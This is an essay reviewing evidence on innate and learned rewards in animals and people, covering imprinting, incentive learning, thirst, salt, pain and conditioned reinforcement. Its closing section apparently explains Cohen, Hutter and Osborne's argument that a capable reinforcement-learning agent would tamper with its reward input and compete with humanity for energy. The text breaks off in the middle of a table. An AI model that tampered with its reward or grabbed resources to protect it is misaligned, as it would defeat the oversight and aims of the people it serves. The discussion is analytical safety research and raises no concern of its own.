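The evidence supports innate detectors for simple patterns, such as a chick's detector for heads. These detectors can direct attention, and they could also reward an animal or train a learned predictor. Nobody has found an innate circuit that responds directly to an abstract concept such as death, and Turner's argument gives a good reason not to expect one. It is still unclear how a chick goes from detecting a simple pattern to recognizing its own mother.

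Suppose that researchers could locate the chick's head detector and switch it on artificially. They could show a newly hatched chick two unfamiliar objects for equal lengths of time, activating the detector whenever object A appeared but never for object B. They would then stop the stimulation and see which object the chick followed. It would help to run two variations, one in which the chick paid equal attention to both objects and another in which the brain's reward signals were blocked during training.

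| Account | Ordinary training | Equal attention | Reward signals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed detector without learning | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| A bias in attention | Prefers A | No preference | Prefers A |
| Shard theory, if the detector triggers reward | Prefers A | Prefers A | No preference |
| Proxy matching | Prefers A | Prefers A | Prefers A |

A brain could use several of these mechanisms at once, so the size of the preference would matter as well as its direction. The researchers would also have to check that blocking reward signals didn't stop the chick from learning altogether.

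The researchers could also test whether the learned representation replaces the detector. Once a chick reliably followed A, they could show it a new object and switch the detector on again. If Cannell is right, the chick should ignore the new object and keep following A.

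## Must an animal learn what hunger, thirst and pain are about?

The chick's head detector responds to something in front of the chick, whereas hunger, thirst and pain start inside the body. A rat's brain can detect without any learning that its blood is too concentrated, but the rat also needs some way of knowing that water is the remedy.

Evolution could have built in the link between dehydration and water, so that a rat looks for water the first time it is dehydrated. Alternatively, a young rat might feel bad when dehydrated but not know what to do about it until it happens to drink and feels better. In that case, a primitive signal could reward the rat for drinking but couldn't direct it to water.

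### Hungry rats and familiar levers

In the 1990s, the psychologists Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson tested what happens when a rat's needs change after it has learned to work for food. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food.
2. The experimenters let some of the rats eat ordinary food until they are full.
3. Some of the full rats then get a chance to eat the food that the lever used to deliver. The others don't.
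4. All the rats get access to the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

The last step prevents the rats from tasting the food during the test and learning from that. Burton and Balleine report that full rats don't press less than they did when hungry until they have eaten that particular food while full. Likewise, rats that learned to press while full don't press more when hungry until they have eaten the food while hungry.

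Balleine and Dickinson called this *incentive learning*, learning how good an outcome is in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state. In one experiment, hungry rats could press a lever or pull a chain, with one action earning food pellets and the other a sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead. The solution would have helped with thirst, but the rats worked harder for it only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Similar experiments have found incentive learning for warmth and for sex. The animal can also have this experience before it learns how to earn the outcome.

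Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues (2018), in *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, repeated the procedure with mice that worked for sugar solution. They controlled hunger by removing food for either 2 or 16 hours a day:

| Hours without food in training | Hours without food at test | Sugar given between training and test | Lever pressing at test, compared with training |
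|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Yes | About the same |
| 2 | 16 | Yes | Higher |
| 2 | 16 | No | Little change |
| 16 | 16 | Yes | Higher |
| 16 | 2 | Yes | Lower |

The hungrier mice needed to taste the sugar, but it didn't matter whether they tasted it in the training box or at home. All the mice that became less hungry got sugar before the test, so we can't tell whether they needed to taste it.

Baltz and colleagues also found that mice licked more when they were hungrier, which suggests that hunger had already made the sugar taste better. When the researchers suppressed activity in the orbital frontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, while the mice were tasting the sugar, hunger still affected their licking but no longer affected how much they pressed the lever the next day. The mice apparently enjoyed the sugar more without learning that it had become more valuable.

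This makes incentive learning seem less strange. Hunger changes the taste of food independently of the lever, and the animal has to taste the food to discover the change. The need for this experience also counts against a simple reading of the homeostatic theories, in which a rat multiplies the water it expects from a lever by its current thirst. Such a rat could revalue the lever as soon as it became thirsty, without first drinking while thirsty.

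But not all behaviour depends on incentive learning. Burton and Balleine note that hunger directly affects habits and automatic reactions to signals of food, such as approaching them. It affects deliberate actions, which an animal takes for their expected results, only after the animal has tasted the food while hungry.

Animals can also learn to respond to a bodily state in ways that don't suit it, such as seeking food when full. Nutrition Insight's *Satiety can prompt a desire to eat more researchers find* reports on experiments by Mark Bouton and colleagues, in which rats learned to work for treats while full and then learned to stop while hungry. When full again, they tended to go back to seeking treats. Fullness had become a cue that treats were available, much as a particular room might.

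### Pups that have never been thirsty

Adult rats have been hungry and thirsty many times, so experiments on them can't show how hunger first became linked to food. Burton and Balleine cite a 2002 study in which Mark Changizi and colleagues deprived rat pups of food and found that they didn't look for any unless they had previously eaten while deprived. More surprisingly, thirsty pups didn't look for water without similar experience. In 1964, Robert Moll found that young rats ate far less than they needed the first time they went without food, and ate more as they gained experience.

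Rat pups can detect dehydration soon after birth. According to Myers and Hall (2001), in *Effects of prior experience with dehydration and water on the time course*, dehydrated pups only two days old swallow more of the water that an experimenter puts in their mouths. But dehydration doesn't make young rats go straight to water until well after weaning. They normally learn to seek it after they start eating dry food, which gives them the experience of drinking while dehydrated.

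*The Acquisition of an Appetite* reports that young rats kept from becoming dehydrated were slower to start seeking water, but that a single pairing of water with dehydration could establish the behavior. Swallowing water when dehydrated therefore seems to be innate, while going to find it is learned, though very quickly.

Myers and Hall gave rats different kinds of experience to test whether the inexperienced rats simply hadn't recognised a water spout. Experience made a difference only if the rats had started drinking by themselves while dehydrated. Dehydration alone and water alone had no effect.

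Even so, the experienced rats didn't drink more overall; they only drank a larger share of their water early in the test. This effect is smaller than we would expect if rats had to learn to be thirsty. The inexperienced rats started slowly, and may have learned from their first few sips what the experienced rats already knew.

A link that appears late might also depend on growth instead of learning. *Effects of hydrational state on ingestion in infant rats* compared deprived pups given infusions of milk or salt water with pups given nothing. Either infusion reduced how much the pups later swallowed at six days old, but only milk did at 15 days. Deprivation seems to affect the youngest pups mainly by dehydrating them, and hunger for nutrients starts to control their intake later. This comparison doesn't show that the older pups had learned anything. The experiments on water-seeking are better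 evidence because they varied the pups' experience.

Early experience can also influence what rats drink when they are thirsty as adults. In *Exclusively drinking sucrose or saline early in life alters adult drinking behavior*, Volcko, Brakey and colleagues (2020) weaned rats onto plain water, sugar water or weak salt water, and gave them nothing else to drink for at least seven weeks. When an injection of concentrated salt made the rats thirsty, those raised on sugar water or salt water drank less plain water than those raised on plain water. After a night without fluids, though, rats raised on sugar water drank as much as rats raised on plain water. The effect of early experience may therefore depend on the kind of thirst.

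### Which drink helped?

Even a rat that looks for water when thirsty has to learn which foods and drinks will rehydrate it. Rehydration comes many minutes after the taste, so the rat needs some way to connect the two.

Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, found that dopamine neurons respond both to drinking and to water later reaching the blood. They recorded from the midbrain of thirsty mice that could drink for five minutes. About 22 per cent of the neurons became active as the mice licked. Roughly ten minutes after the mice started drinking, when the bottle was gone, 39 per cent became active, at about the time when water reaches the blood.

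Grove and colleagues then separated taste from rehydration. When mice drank very salty water, which dehydrates them, the neurons responded to the licking but the second wave didn't follow. When the researchers put water directly into the stomach through a tube, the second wave came without any licking. Injecting water into the abdomen made many of the neurons more active, and injecting concentrated salt made them less active, so their activity tracked the concentration of the blood.

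Liquid food in the stomach also activated some dopamine neurons, but a neuron's response to food didn't predict its response to water, and its response during licking didn't predict its response afterwards. The midbrain therefore seems to contain different groups of neurons that respond to tasting, to nutrients in the gut and to rehydration.

To find out whether mice learn from the later signals, Grove and colleagues gave them two drinks with different flavours. Whenever a mouse licked the first drink, a pump put an equal volume of water into its stomach. When it licked the second, the pump delivered an equal volume of salt water. At first, the mice could not tell from the taste which drink would rehydrate them. After three one-hour sessions with each drink, the mice chose between the two flavours with the pump turned off. They strongly preferred the one that had come with water.

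In a second version, the mice could drink for only the first ten minutes of each hour. The researchers used light to silence dopamine neurons for the other fifty, while the mice were absorbing the liquid. These mice developed no preference, whereas mice without the light-sensitive protein did. Mice therefore need dopamine activity after a drink to learn what the drink did.

This complicates the earlier argument that rehydration comes too late to be much use as a reward. As we would expect from that argument, researchers have failed to get animals to work for water delivered only to the stomach. Yet the same delayed signal can teach a mouse about a flavour, so the brain seems to link rehydration to a taste much more readily than to a lever press. The mice had to learn which flavour was followed by rehydration. They probably didn't have to learn that rehydration was good, since it is hard to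 see what later reward it could have been predicting, but recordings from adult mice can't prove this.

When Grove and colleagues artificially activated thirst neurons in mice that had plenty of water, the mice drank eagerly. Activity in their dopamine neurons barely changed until water arrived, and then those neurons responded more strongly than usual. In this part of the brain, thirst seems to adjust how rewarding water is more than it acts as a punishment.

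### Real and artificial hunger

Hunger seems to be more than a general feeling of need, which should make signals for food and water equally exciting. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, trained mice to put their noses into one port for food after one tone and into another port for water after a second tone. Hungry mice earned the reward on 68 per cent of food trials and 29 per cent of water trials, while thirsty mice earned it on 28 per cent of food trials and 70 per cent of water trials.

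Dopamine neurons also responded more strongly to the tone for whatever the mouse lacked. Most individual neurons responded to both tones, even though food and water activate largely different neurons after an animal swallows them. Mamaligas and colleagues infer that the brain probably adjusts the response to each tone before it reaches the dopamine neurons.

They then created artificial hunger by activating *AgRP neurons*, cells in the hypothalamus that become active when an animal goes without food. Mice that had eaten and drunk as much as they wanted now completed 65 per cent of food trials, up from 22 per cent. Their dopamine response to the food tone grew even larger than in real hunger, while the response to the water tone didn't change.

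Activating a few thousand neurons in the hypothalamus can evidently make an animal seek food in particular. But these mice had practised the task for up to eight sessions while slightly short of both food and water, so they had already learned what each tone meant and what each reward was like when they needed it. A much better test would use a mouse that had never gone without food. If activating its AgRP neurons made it search for food straight away, the link between those neurons and food would have to be innate.

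### The case of salt

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported an experiment of roughly that kind with salt in 2013. Rats rushed to the salt lever the first time their bodies seemed to need salt. Incentive learning can't explain this, because the rats hadn't yet tasted salt in that state.

Other evidence suggests that a shortage of sodium is innately linked to the taste of salt. Rats lose sodium after surgeons remove their adrenal glands, and they then develop a preference for salt even if experimenters have previously taught them to avoid it. The rats still had to learn that the lever went with that taste.

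One likely reason these rats could adjust at once, when Balleine's could not, is that they didn't have to press the lever. The lever signalled that salty water was coming, and Burton and Balleine expect automatic reactions, such as approaching a signal, to change directly with the animal's needs. If they are right, a rat might run to a signal for salt and yet fail to perform a deliberate action that had earned salt in the past. The salt result would then show that a need can be linked to a taste from birth, but not that deliberate choices can adjust to a need without experience.

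Dopamine recordings complicate the answer. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) discusses experiments by Jackson Cone and colleagues, who trained rats with a signal that came before an infusion of salt water. Some of the rats had enough sodium during training and were short of it only at the test. Their dopamine neurons responded to the salt but not to the signal, as if the rats had never learned what the signal meant.

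Van Swieten and Bogacz explain this by making learning depend on need. In their model, an animal's estimate V of a reward r changes in proportion to

m²(r − V)

where m is how much the animal needs the reward. They set m to 0.2 for a rat with nearly enough sodium and 2 for a depleted one. Because the model squares the need, the first rat learns 100 times more slowly. This fits the recordings but, like the similar rule that Millidge and colleagues proposed, it doesn't fit Robinson and Berridge's rats. Perhaps rats can remember that a signal means "salty" without their dopamine neurons treating it as valuable. In any case, the dopamine response to salt itself also supports an innate link between sodium shortage and its taste.

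### How pain differs

Pain usually starts within a second of its cause, while the benefits of a meal can take half an hour to appear. An animal in pain therefore has far fewer earlier events to consider as possible causes. Pain also has a location, such as a burnt paw, but hunger doesn't indicate where to find food.

Another difference is that pain has no obvious setpoint. An animal can have too little or too much water in its blood, but it can't have too little pain, and it can't consume something to restore the right amount. It needs to know what caused the pain and how to get away.

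Part of the response to pain is clearly innate, since newborn babies pull a foot away when a nurse pricks the heel, but learning what to avoid is a different matter. In 2000, Regina Sullivan and colleagues reported that very young rat pups came to approach an odour after the researchers had paired it with a mild shock, while slightly older pups learned to avoid it. A painful shock therefore doesn't automatically teach avoidance at every age. The younger pups' behaviour makes some sense, because a pup in the nest can't survive without its mother, even if she sometimes steps on it.

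Ronald Melzack and Thomas Scott published the best-known experiment on early experience and pain in 1957. They raised Scottish terriers in closed cages that kept them from other dogs and from most everyday knocks and scrapes. Other puppies from the same litters grew up normally. Once the dogs were adults, the researchers tested them with a toy car that gave an electric shock when it touched them. The normal dogs learned to avoid it after an average of about 6 shocks, while the isolated dogs needed about 25.

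When an experimenter held out a burning match, many of the isolated dogs pushed their noses into the flame, pulled back by reflex, and then did it again. They often did not try to escape from someone who pricked them with a pin, and some stayed closer to that person afterwards.

The isolated dogs did eventually avoid the car, which they would have had no reason to do if the shocks hadn't bothered them, so the experiment doesn't show that dogs must learn that pain is bad. They may have been slow to work out where the pain was coming from. They were also wildly excitable outside their cages, so they might have had trouble paying attention. Isolation deprived them of company, play and exercise as well as minor injuries, and we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered. A fairer test would compare them with dogs that grew up in ordinary company but never got hurt, but it would be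 almost impossible to arrange and cruel to carry out.

### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, a condition called *congenital insensitivity to pain*. In 2006, James Cox, Geoffrey Woods and colleagues described six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. The children could feel touch, warmth and pressure. The researchers traced the condition to a gene called SCN9A, which nerve cells need to send pain signals.

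All six children had injured their lips or tongues by biting them when they were small, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. The older children had learned which events were supposed to hurt. Some acted as if they were in pain after a tackle at football.

In the same year, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied 12 patients with congenital insensitivity to pain. The patients rated various accidents as less painful than other people did, at least when they couldn't see or hear the victim's reaction. They recognised pain in faces about as well as other people did.

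People who have never felt pain can still learn a good deal about it from others. But this knowledge does little to protect a small child, who chews thousands of times before being old enough to understand a warning about biting their tongue. We also can't learn from these people whether avoiding pain is innate or learned in everyone else, because they lack the signal and we can't observe how they would respond to it. Some other forms of the condition also affect intelligence or the ability to sweat, which makes it harder to attribute every injury to the absence of pain.

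Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated people with leprosy, came closer to testing what a pain signal has to be like. Leprosy can destroy the nerves that carry pain, so in the 1970s his team built pressure sensors that warned patients with a sound or a light when they were about to injure themselves. By Brand's account, the patients often ignored the warnings. The team then replaced them with an electric shock to a part of the body that could still feel, and some patients switched the device off whenever they wanted to do something that would trigger a shock. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from adults who had lost pain sensation in parts of their bodies, but it suggests that a warning of damage has to be unpleasant and impossible to turn off if it is to protect people reliably.

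### Where the innate links stop

The evidence differs a great deal from one need to another:

| Signal | What seems innate | What seems learned | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst | Swallowing more when dehydrated; probably the reward from rehydration | Going to look for water; which drinks rehydrate | Good for swallowing and for learning about drinks; less certain for water-seeking, where experience mainly speeds up the start of drinking |
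| Hunger | Probably greater pleasure in food | How much a particular food is worth when hungry or full; perhaps looking for food at all | Strong for particular foods; thin for a pup's first search |
| Sodium shortage | Attraction to the taste of salt | Which places and signals go with salt | Strong for taste; mixed for signals |
| Pain | Pulling away; probably its unpleasantness | What causes it and how to escape | Strong for reflexes; weak for the rest |

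Most of the innate links in the table involve something already touching the body or inside it, such as salt on the tongue, water in the mouth or a flame against the skin. We would expect this if Turner is right about what the genome can specify, because signals from the tongue and skin reach the brain by predictable routes.

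## Do acquired rewards stay tied to the primitive ones?

A banknote has no taste and relieves no pain, yet people will work all day for one. Most of them would lose interest if shops stopped accepting it, so they seem to want money for what it buys. But a miser who never spends anything seems to want the money itself. When a rat presses a lever for a light that used to come on before food, we can likewise ask whether it wants the light itself or wants it only because of the food.

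Rigoli argues that things like the light can become ends in themselves, so that learning changes an animal's reward function as well as its predictions of reward. If he is right, an animal could keep pursuing something after the innate reward it was learned from had lost its value. The opposing view is that the reward function stays as evolution left it, and that what look like new ends are means the animal overvalues.

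### Working for a cue after the food has gone bad

To test whether a light has become a conditioned reinforcer for a rat, experimenters first pair the light with sugar. They then give the rat a lever that turns on the light but never delivers sugar. If the rat presses this lever more than one that does nothing, the light must be the reason, but the rat may still be hoping for sugar.

In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement* (2005), Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues tested whether an acquired reward stays tied to the primitive one. They used *outcome devaluation*, which means making an outcome less desirable to see whether behaviour still depends on it. After pairing a cue with sugar water, they gave rats the sugar water together with lithium chloride, which makes them sick. The rats still pressed a lever for the cue, which Rigoli takes as proof that they valued the cue for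 itself.

*Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (Burke, Franz and colleagues, 2007) describes a similar test on 11 rats. A 30-second cue came before three flavoured sugar pellets. Some of the rats then got lithium chloride after eating the pellets, until they refused the pellets. The others got the drug and the pellets on different days. Finally, the rats could press a lever or pull a chain. One action produced the food cue for one second, and the other produced a control cue for one second.

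The rats worked more for the food cue (p = 0.043), and making the pellets sickening had no detectable effect (p > 0.6). Eleven rats are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but 12 more, the controls in an experiment on brain damage, behaved the same way.

*Amphetamine-induced enhancement of responding for conditioned reward in rats* (Gerdjikov, Baker and Beninger, 2010) reports a less clear result from 27 rats, with three seconds of darkness as the cue. Sickness sharply reduced how many pellets the rats ate. Its effect on lever pressing was not significant (p = 0.11), but there could still have been a real reduction. Some of the rats were also on amphetamine, which made them work harder for the cue. It seems safe to conclude that rats will work for a cue after they have developed an aversion to the food, but they may work less hard.

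### Two steps from food

Rigoli also relies on an experiment by Robert Rescorla, which had four steps:

1. A light came on before food, until animals responded to the light.
2. A tone came before the light, without any food, until they responded to the tone too.
3. The experimenters devalued the food, for example by letting the animals eat until they were full.
4. They presented the light and the tone and watched how the animals responded.

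Learning about the tone in this way is called *second-order conditioning*. Rigoli reports that the animals stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone.

The response to the light may not have been lost as completely as that. *Devaluation of Pavlovian conditioning in the 10-day-old rat* (Kraemer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 1992) describes a 1975 experiment by Peter Holland and Rescorla in which a tone that signalled food made rats more active. After the experimenters paired the food with high-speed spinning, the rats were less active at the tone than control rats. Burke and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that devaluing food leaves second-order responses intact.

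The light probably makes the rat expect food, so its response to the light changes when the food does. The tone never came before food, so the rat may have linked it directly to the excitement that the light produced. Spoiling the food would not change that link, which would explain why the response to the tone depends less on food, even though the tone is further removed from it.

Fear works similarly. Rats can learn to fear a light that comes before a shock, and then a tone that comes before the light. If the light then keeps coming without the shock, they stop fearing it but still fear the tone.

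Rescorla's result for the light seems to contradict Parkinson's, since Rescorla's animals lost interest in a cue for devalued food while Parkinson's rats worked for one. Rigoli explains this by treating the light as partly a means and partly an end. The experiments also measured different behaviors. Rescorla measured how animals responded when the light came on, whereas Parkinson measured whether rats would work to turn it on. Nobody has tested whether rats will work for the tone after the food has lost its value.

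### A value that nothing has corrected

Another explanation needs no change in the reward function. Suppose a rat stores a single number V for the light, and each pairing with sugar closes half the gap between V and the sugar's reward of 10. Over three pairings, V rises from 0 to 5, 7.5 and 8.75. The rat then gets sick from sugar without the light present. It now dislikes sugar, but V stays at 8.75 because the rat has had no chance to correct it. Psychologists call a stored number like V a *cached* value.

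When the rat first presses the lever and the light comes on, its prediction error, with γ = 0.9, is

0 + 0.9 × 8.75 − 0 ≈ 7.9

The reward for the light is zero, but the error is large and positive, so the rat learns to press. A textbook reinforcement learning agent with a fixed reward function would therefore behave like Parkinson's rats. The same reasoning applies to the tone, which got its value from the light while the food was still good. Shard theory would also predict that such pressing outlasts the reward, at least for a while.

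Rigoli agrees that the light has a cached value but adds that the rat uses that value as part of its reward function when it plans. He expects critics to object that cached values by definition don't belong in a reward function, and replies that anyone who accepts that reward functions can be learned must be open to something like this. That is a fair reason to consider the idea, but it doesn't show that rats plan this way.

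A forecast and an end should come apart once the rat has seen the light many times without sugar. Each such light should halve the forecast in the example, to 4.4, then 2.2, and so on. If the light is an end, the absence of sugar shouldn't matter. We could therefore repeat Parkinson's procedure, show some of the rats the light on its own in several different boxes, and then test them in a new one:

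| What the light is to the rat | Test straight after the sickness | Test after many lights without sugar |
|---|---|---|
| A means, judged by what sugar is worth now | Doesn't work for the light | Doesn't work for the light |
| A stored forecast | Works for it | Doesn't work for it |
| An end | Works for it | Works for it |

Existing evidence leans towards the stored forecast, since animals gradually stop working for a cue that no longer leads to food. But Rigoli notes that a response that dies out in one box often returns in another, so the animal may not have lost the underlying value. This is why the experiment uses several boxes.

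The decline can be slow. Gerdjikov and colleagues tested 36 other rats for half an hour on each of four days, and every day the rats worked more for the darkness than for nothing, although no food came. Each rat was on amphetamine for three of those days. In most of their training sessions, only a third of the dark periods had led to food, so the rats would have learned little from another dark period without it.

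If animals can also unlearn ends, as a defender of ends could say, then the last two rows of the table make the same predictions. The dispute is then only about words, unless ends do something in planning that forecasts can't. We could test this by teaching a rat that a lever produces a light and a chain produces a tone, before it cares about the light or the tone. Then, in a different place, we would pair the light with sugar and later spoil the sugar. Finally, we would return the rat to the lever and chain, with both disconnected. If the rat plans for the light, it should go straight to the lever. If a stored value only strengthens actions that have just produced the light, the rat should have no preference. Only a failure would be decisive, because a rat could also pass by looking one step ahead and using a stored forecast for the rest, as Go programs do.

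### What the animal learned about the cue

Burke and colleagues found that a cue's independence from food depends on what the rat has learned from it. They used two flavours of pellet that rats liked equally, such as banana and grape:

1. Cue A came before banana pellets and cue B before grape pellets.
2. A and a new cue X came together before banana. The rat already expected banana, so it had nothing to learn about X.
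3. B and a new cue Y came together before banana. The rat expected something equally good, so only the flavour was a surprise.

The rats should therefore have learned that Y meant banana, but not that Y meant anything better than they already expected. In the final test, they worked as hard for Y as for A, and harder for both than for X. This experiment had only five rats. In a companion study, rats completely stopped working for Y once the banana pellets had lost their value.

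Two cues can therefore be equally attractive even though only one depends on the food's current value. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex worked normally for A but not for Y, which also distinguishes the two cues. We can't tell from a rat's pressing which kind of cue it is working for until we spoil the food.

Long training might also loosen the tie. Rats that have pressed a lever for food over many sessions often keep pressing after the food has lost its value, whereas rats with little training stop. Rigoli suggests that cues may likewise stay rewarding after the food loses its value, but nobody has tested this. Peter Holland found that rats' responses to a signal for food still depended on the food's value after long training, so long training doesn't always have this effect.

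The effect of devaluation can also wear off. Kraemer and colleagues taught ten-day-old rat pups to like the smell of lemon by pairing it with warmth, then paired warmth with shocks. Fifteen minutes later, the pups no longer preferred lemon, but pups tested after 48 hours preferred it again. They may have forgotten the shocks or relearned in the nest that warmth is good. If an animal still works for a cue after the food paired with it has been devalued, the experimenter should check that the animal still rejects the food.

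### Wanting what other people want

People can learn from one another which actions work. In an experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues, children who saw an adult rewarded for attacking a doll were more likely to attack it themselves. They only needed to learn that attacking the doll brought a reward they already wanted. In what Rigoli calls *imitative incentive learning*, an observer sees someone pursue an outcome and comes to want it too, even if it was neutral before and the observer never receives anything good with it.

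Much of the evidence has simpler explanations. In one study, people who read about someone trying to earn money then pursued money more, but only if they already cared about it. In another, people's preferences shifted towards those of a stranger they had been choosing for, but the stranger's feedback may have rewarded the shift. In a third, people came to favour a picture that someone else had chosen, perhaps because they thought it was more likely to pay.

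Rigoli finds the best evidence in a study by Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek of children aged three to five. At first, giving a child plastic discs for correct answers made no difference to the child's performance. The child then watched other children receive discs while they worked. Afterwards, discs improved the child's performance on a new task. The child had never seen a disc exchanged for anything, so Rigoli concludes that the discs had become an end in themselves.

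This argument has a gap because the children never watched anyone pursue a disc. They could see the others receive discs but not what the others did to get them. They may have taken a disc as a sign of an adult's approval or of being treated like everyone else. Rigoli's design would be a stricter test. An observer watches someone press a lever to make a light appear, and later gets a chain that produces the same light. An observer who only copied the action would have no reason to pull the chain. Testing the observer alone would help, since there would be nobody to please.

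### Reaching a goal as a reward

In laboratory tasks, people sometimes seem to treat success itself as a reward. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalysed an experiment with 800 participants, who learned by trial and error which picture in each pair paid more often:

| Picture | Shown with | Payment | Average points |
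|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 10 points, 75% of the time | 7.5 |
| B | A | 10 points, 25% of the time | 2.5 |
| C | D | 1 point, 75% of the time | 0.75 |
| D | C | 1 point, 25% of the time | 0.25 |

Later, participants had to choose between B and C. B was worth more than three times as many points as C, but they chose it only 42 per cent of the time.

Molinaro and Collins explain this by adding a reward for reaching one's goal, which here is to pick the better option:

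total reward = ω × goal reward + (1 − ω) × points

The goal reward is all or nothing, and the weight a person gives it, ω, averaged 0.56. In a simplified calculation, 10 points count as 1, 1 point counts as 0.1, and the goal is reached, for a reward of 1, whenever a picture pays. B is then worth 0.25 and C about 0.45, so C is the better choice. If only points counted, B would be better, at 0.25 compared with 0.075 for C.

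People might also make this choice without goals if they rescale each payment to the range available at the time, so that 10 points in one pair feel like 1 point in the other. Molinaro and Collins estimated that the goal model best described 34 per cent of participants and the rescaling model 19 per cent, with three other models best describing the rest. The two accounts differ more clearly with three options worth 14, 50 and 86 points. The middle option gets half the maximum reward under rescaling but no goal reward. In a new experiment with options worth about these amounts, and in two further versions of it, the goal model again did better.

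Participants gave the goal more weight when it was easier to identify. The average ω was 0.60 for those who also saw what the other picture would have given them, and 0.53 for those who didn't. Molinaro and Collins also cite Samuel McDougle and colleagues, who found that people can attach value to an abstract goal they have encountered only once. Conditioned reinforcement would normally need repeated pairings with something good.

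Researchers still inferred these rewards from choices, and two different reward functions can produce the same choices. The experiment also doesn't show that success has no biological source. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan count competence among people's innate motives. If they are right, evolution could have made reaching a goal rewarding, while people learn from experience which goals to pursue.

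### How far a reward can drift

Burton and Balleine trace all reward to the regulation of the body. In their account, even the sight of meat becomes attractive only after an animal has linked it to the state of being fed. Rewards could originate this way without continuing to depend on bodily regulation.

Evidence from rats shows one way the tie between acquired and primitive rewards can loosen. Rats first learned that a cue signalled water. When that cue was then presented with a new one before food, they learned less about the new cue than they otherwise would have. They seem to have treated food as adding little to the good outcome they already expected. So part of what a rat learns about a cue is that something good is coming, whether food or water, and that part can persist after the rat loses interest in either one.

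But stored values support only short chains of cues. Suppose the light is worth 10 when an experimenter starts playing a tone before it and stops giving food. On each trial, the tone's value moves 20 per cent of the way towards the light's, and the light then loses 20 per cent of its own. The tone reaches 2, 3.2 and 3.8 on the first three trials, peaks at about 4.1, and then declines along with the light. A third cue would gain even less value. To build a longer chain, the experimenter would have to keep bringing back the food.

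This limit doesn't apply to money, because money can buy many different things. Someone put off food by illness can still use money to pay the rent, so wanting it as much as before doesn't show that they value it for its own sake. To test that, we would have to devalue everything money buys.

The approval of others may count in a different way. Arpaly and Schroeder, whose theory Pober revises, distinguish wanting something as a means to an end from wanting it as an instance of that end. In their example, a novice dancer wants his partner's smile because it is a form of approval. If the children wanted the plastic discs in the same way, the discs were only a new form of an old reward.

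In animals, an acquired reward can outlast the primitive reward it came from while the animal has little chance to correct it. It lasts best when the animal has learned that the cue is good rather than which food it brings. None of these experiments has shown a cue keeping its appeal after appearing many times, in many places, without the primitive reward.

Rigoli suggests that someone rewarded for attending services and obeying their parents might infer a general end, such as respect for tradition, and then pursue it in new situations. He admits that this is speculation. He also cites evidence that people form their ethical values mostly in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them as adults. These values may have become ends in themselves, but their persistence alone doesn't show this, because families and neighbours usually go on rewarding them.

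## What would an artificial agent learn from a primitive reward signal?

An engineer who gives a machine a few hard-wired reward signals has to expect mix-ups like the rat's taste for saccharin. Suppose a robot looks after an elderly man, and its reward rises when a wristband detects that he is in less pain. The robot might come to value the man's comfort, as the engineer hoped. It might instead value low readings on the wristband, in which case taking the wristband off him would work equally well. Or it might value something that merely accompanied low readings in training, such as plumped-up cushions.

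All three robots could behave identically during training. Researchers disagree about which one the engineer should expect, and their answers depend partly on how well the robot can reason about where its reward comes from.

### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable agent would end up pursuing the reading. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment that removes the usual worry about choosing a bad reward. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures exactly how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The argument has six steps:

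1. To choose good actions, the agent has to predict its reward, so it forms hypotheses about where the reward comes from.
2. Two hypotheses fit all of its past data. On the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the box. On the *proximal* model, it is the number that the camera sees.
3. The two models can recommend different plans, so the agent has a reason to find out which is right.
4. It puts a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera.
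5. The reward matches the paper, so the agent rejects the distal model.
6. From then on, it tries to maximise the number that the camera sees.

The experiment had to come out this way because the designers connected the reward to the camera, even though they cared about the box. The agent's conclusion is therefore correct. The number on the box is perfect, but the agent still interferes with its delivery. Cohen therefore thinks that examples like the boat that circled a lagoon for points can mislead, because they suggest that a more careful designer would have avoided the problem.

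Cohen and Hutter explain in an article for The Decoder that this would be dangerous because the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people who might interfere. It would therefore compete with humanity for all the energy on Earth.

Whether the agent bothers to run the test depends on what it expects to gain. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and honest work can't raise it further, while a sheet of paper with a 1 on it would give a reward of 1 if the proximal model is right. The test costs 0.1 in lost work. The expected gain is then the probability of the proximal model, times 0.4, times the number of steps left:

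| Probability of the proximal model | Steps left | Expected gain | Worth a cost of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 5 | 0.000000002 | No |
| One in a billion | 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | No |
| One in a hundred | 5 | 0.02 | No |
| One in a hundred | 1,000 | 4 | Yes |

A chess program belongs in the upper half of the table. The hypothesis "I get a reward for winning" is very simple, whereas the rival proximal model has to include a planet, a computer and a procedure for scoring games. If an agent halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to describe it, 30 extra bits make the hypothesis about a billion times less likely. But an agent that works in the physical world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model needs few extra bits.

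### What the argument assumes

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne state their assumptions openly, and each one suggests a way to avoid the conclusion:

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its reward at least as well as a person would | A narrow task that a fixed routine can handle |
| It plans rationally and recognises the value of information | A design that deliberately prevents this |
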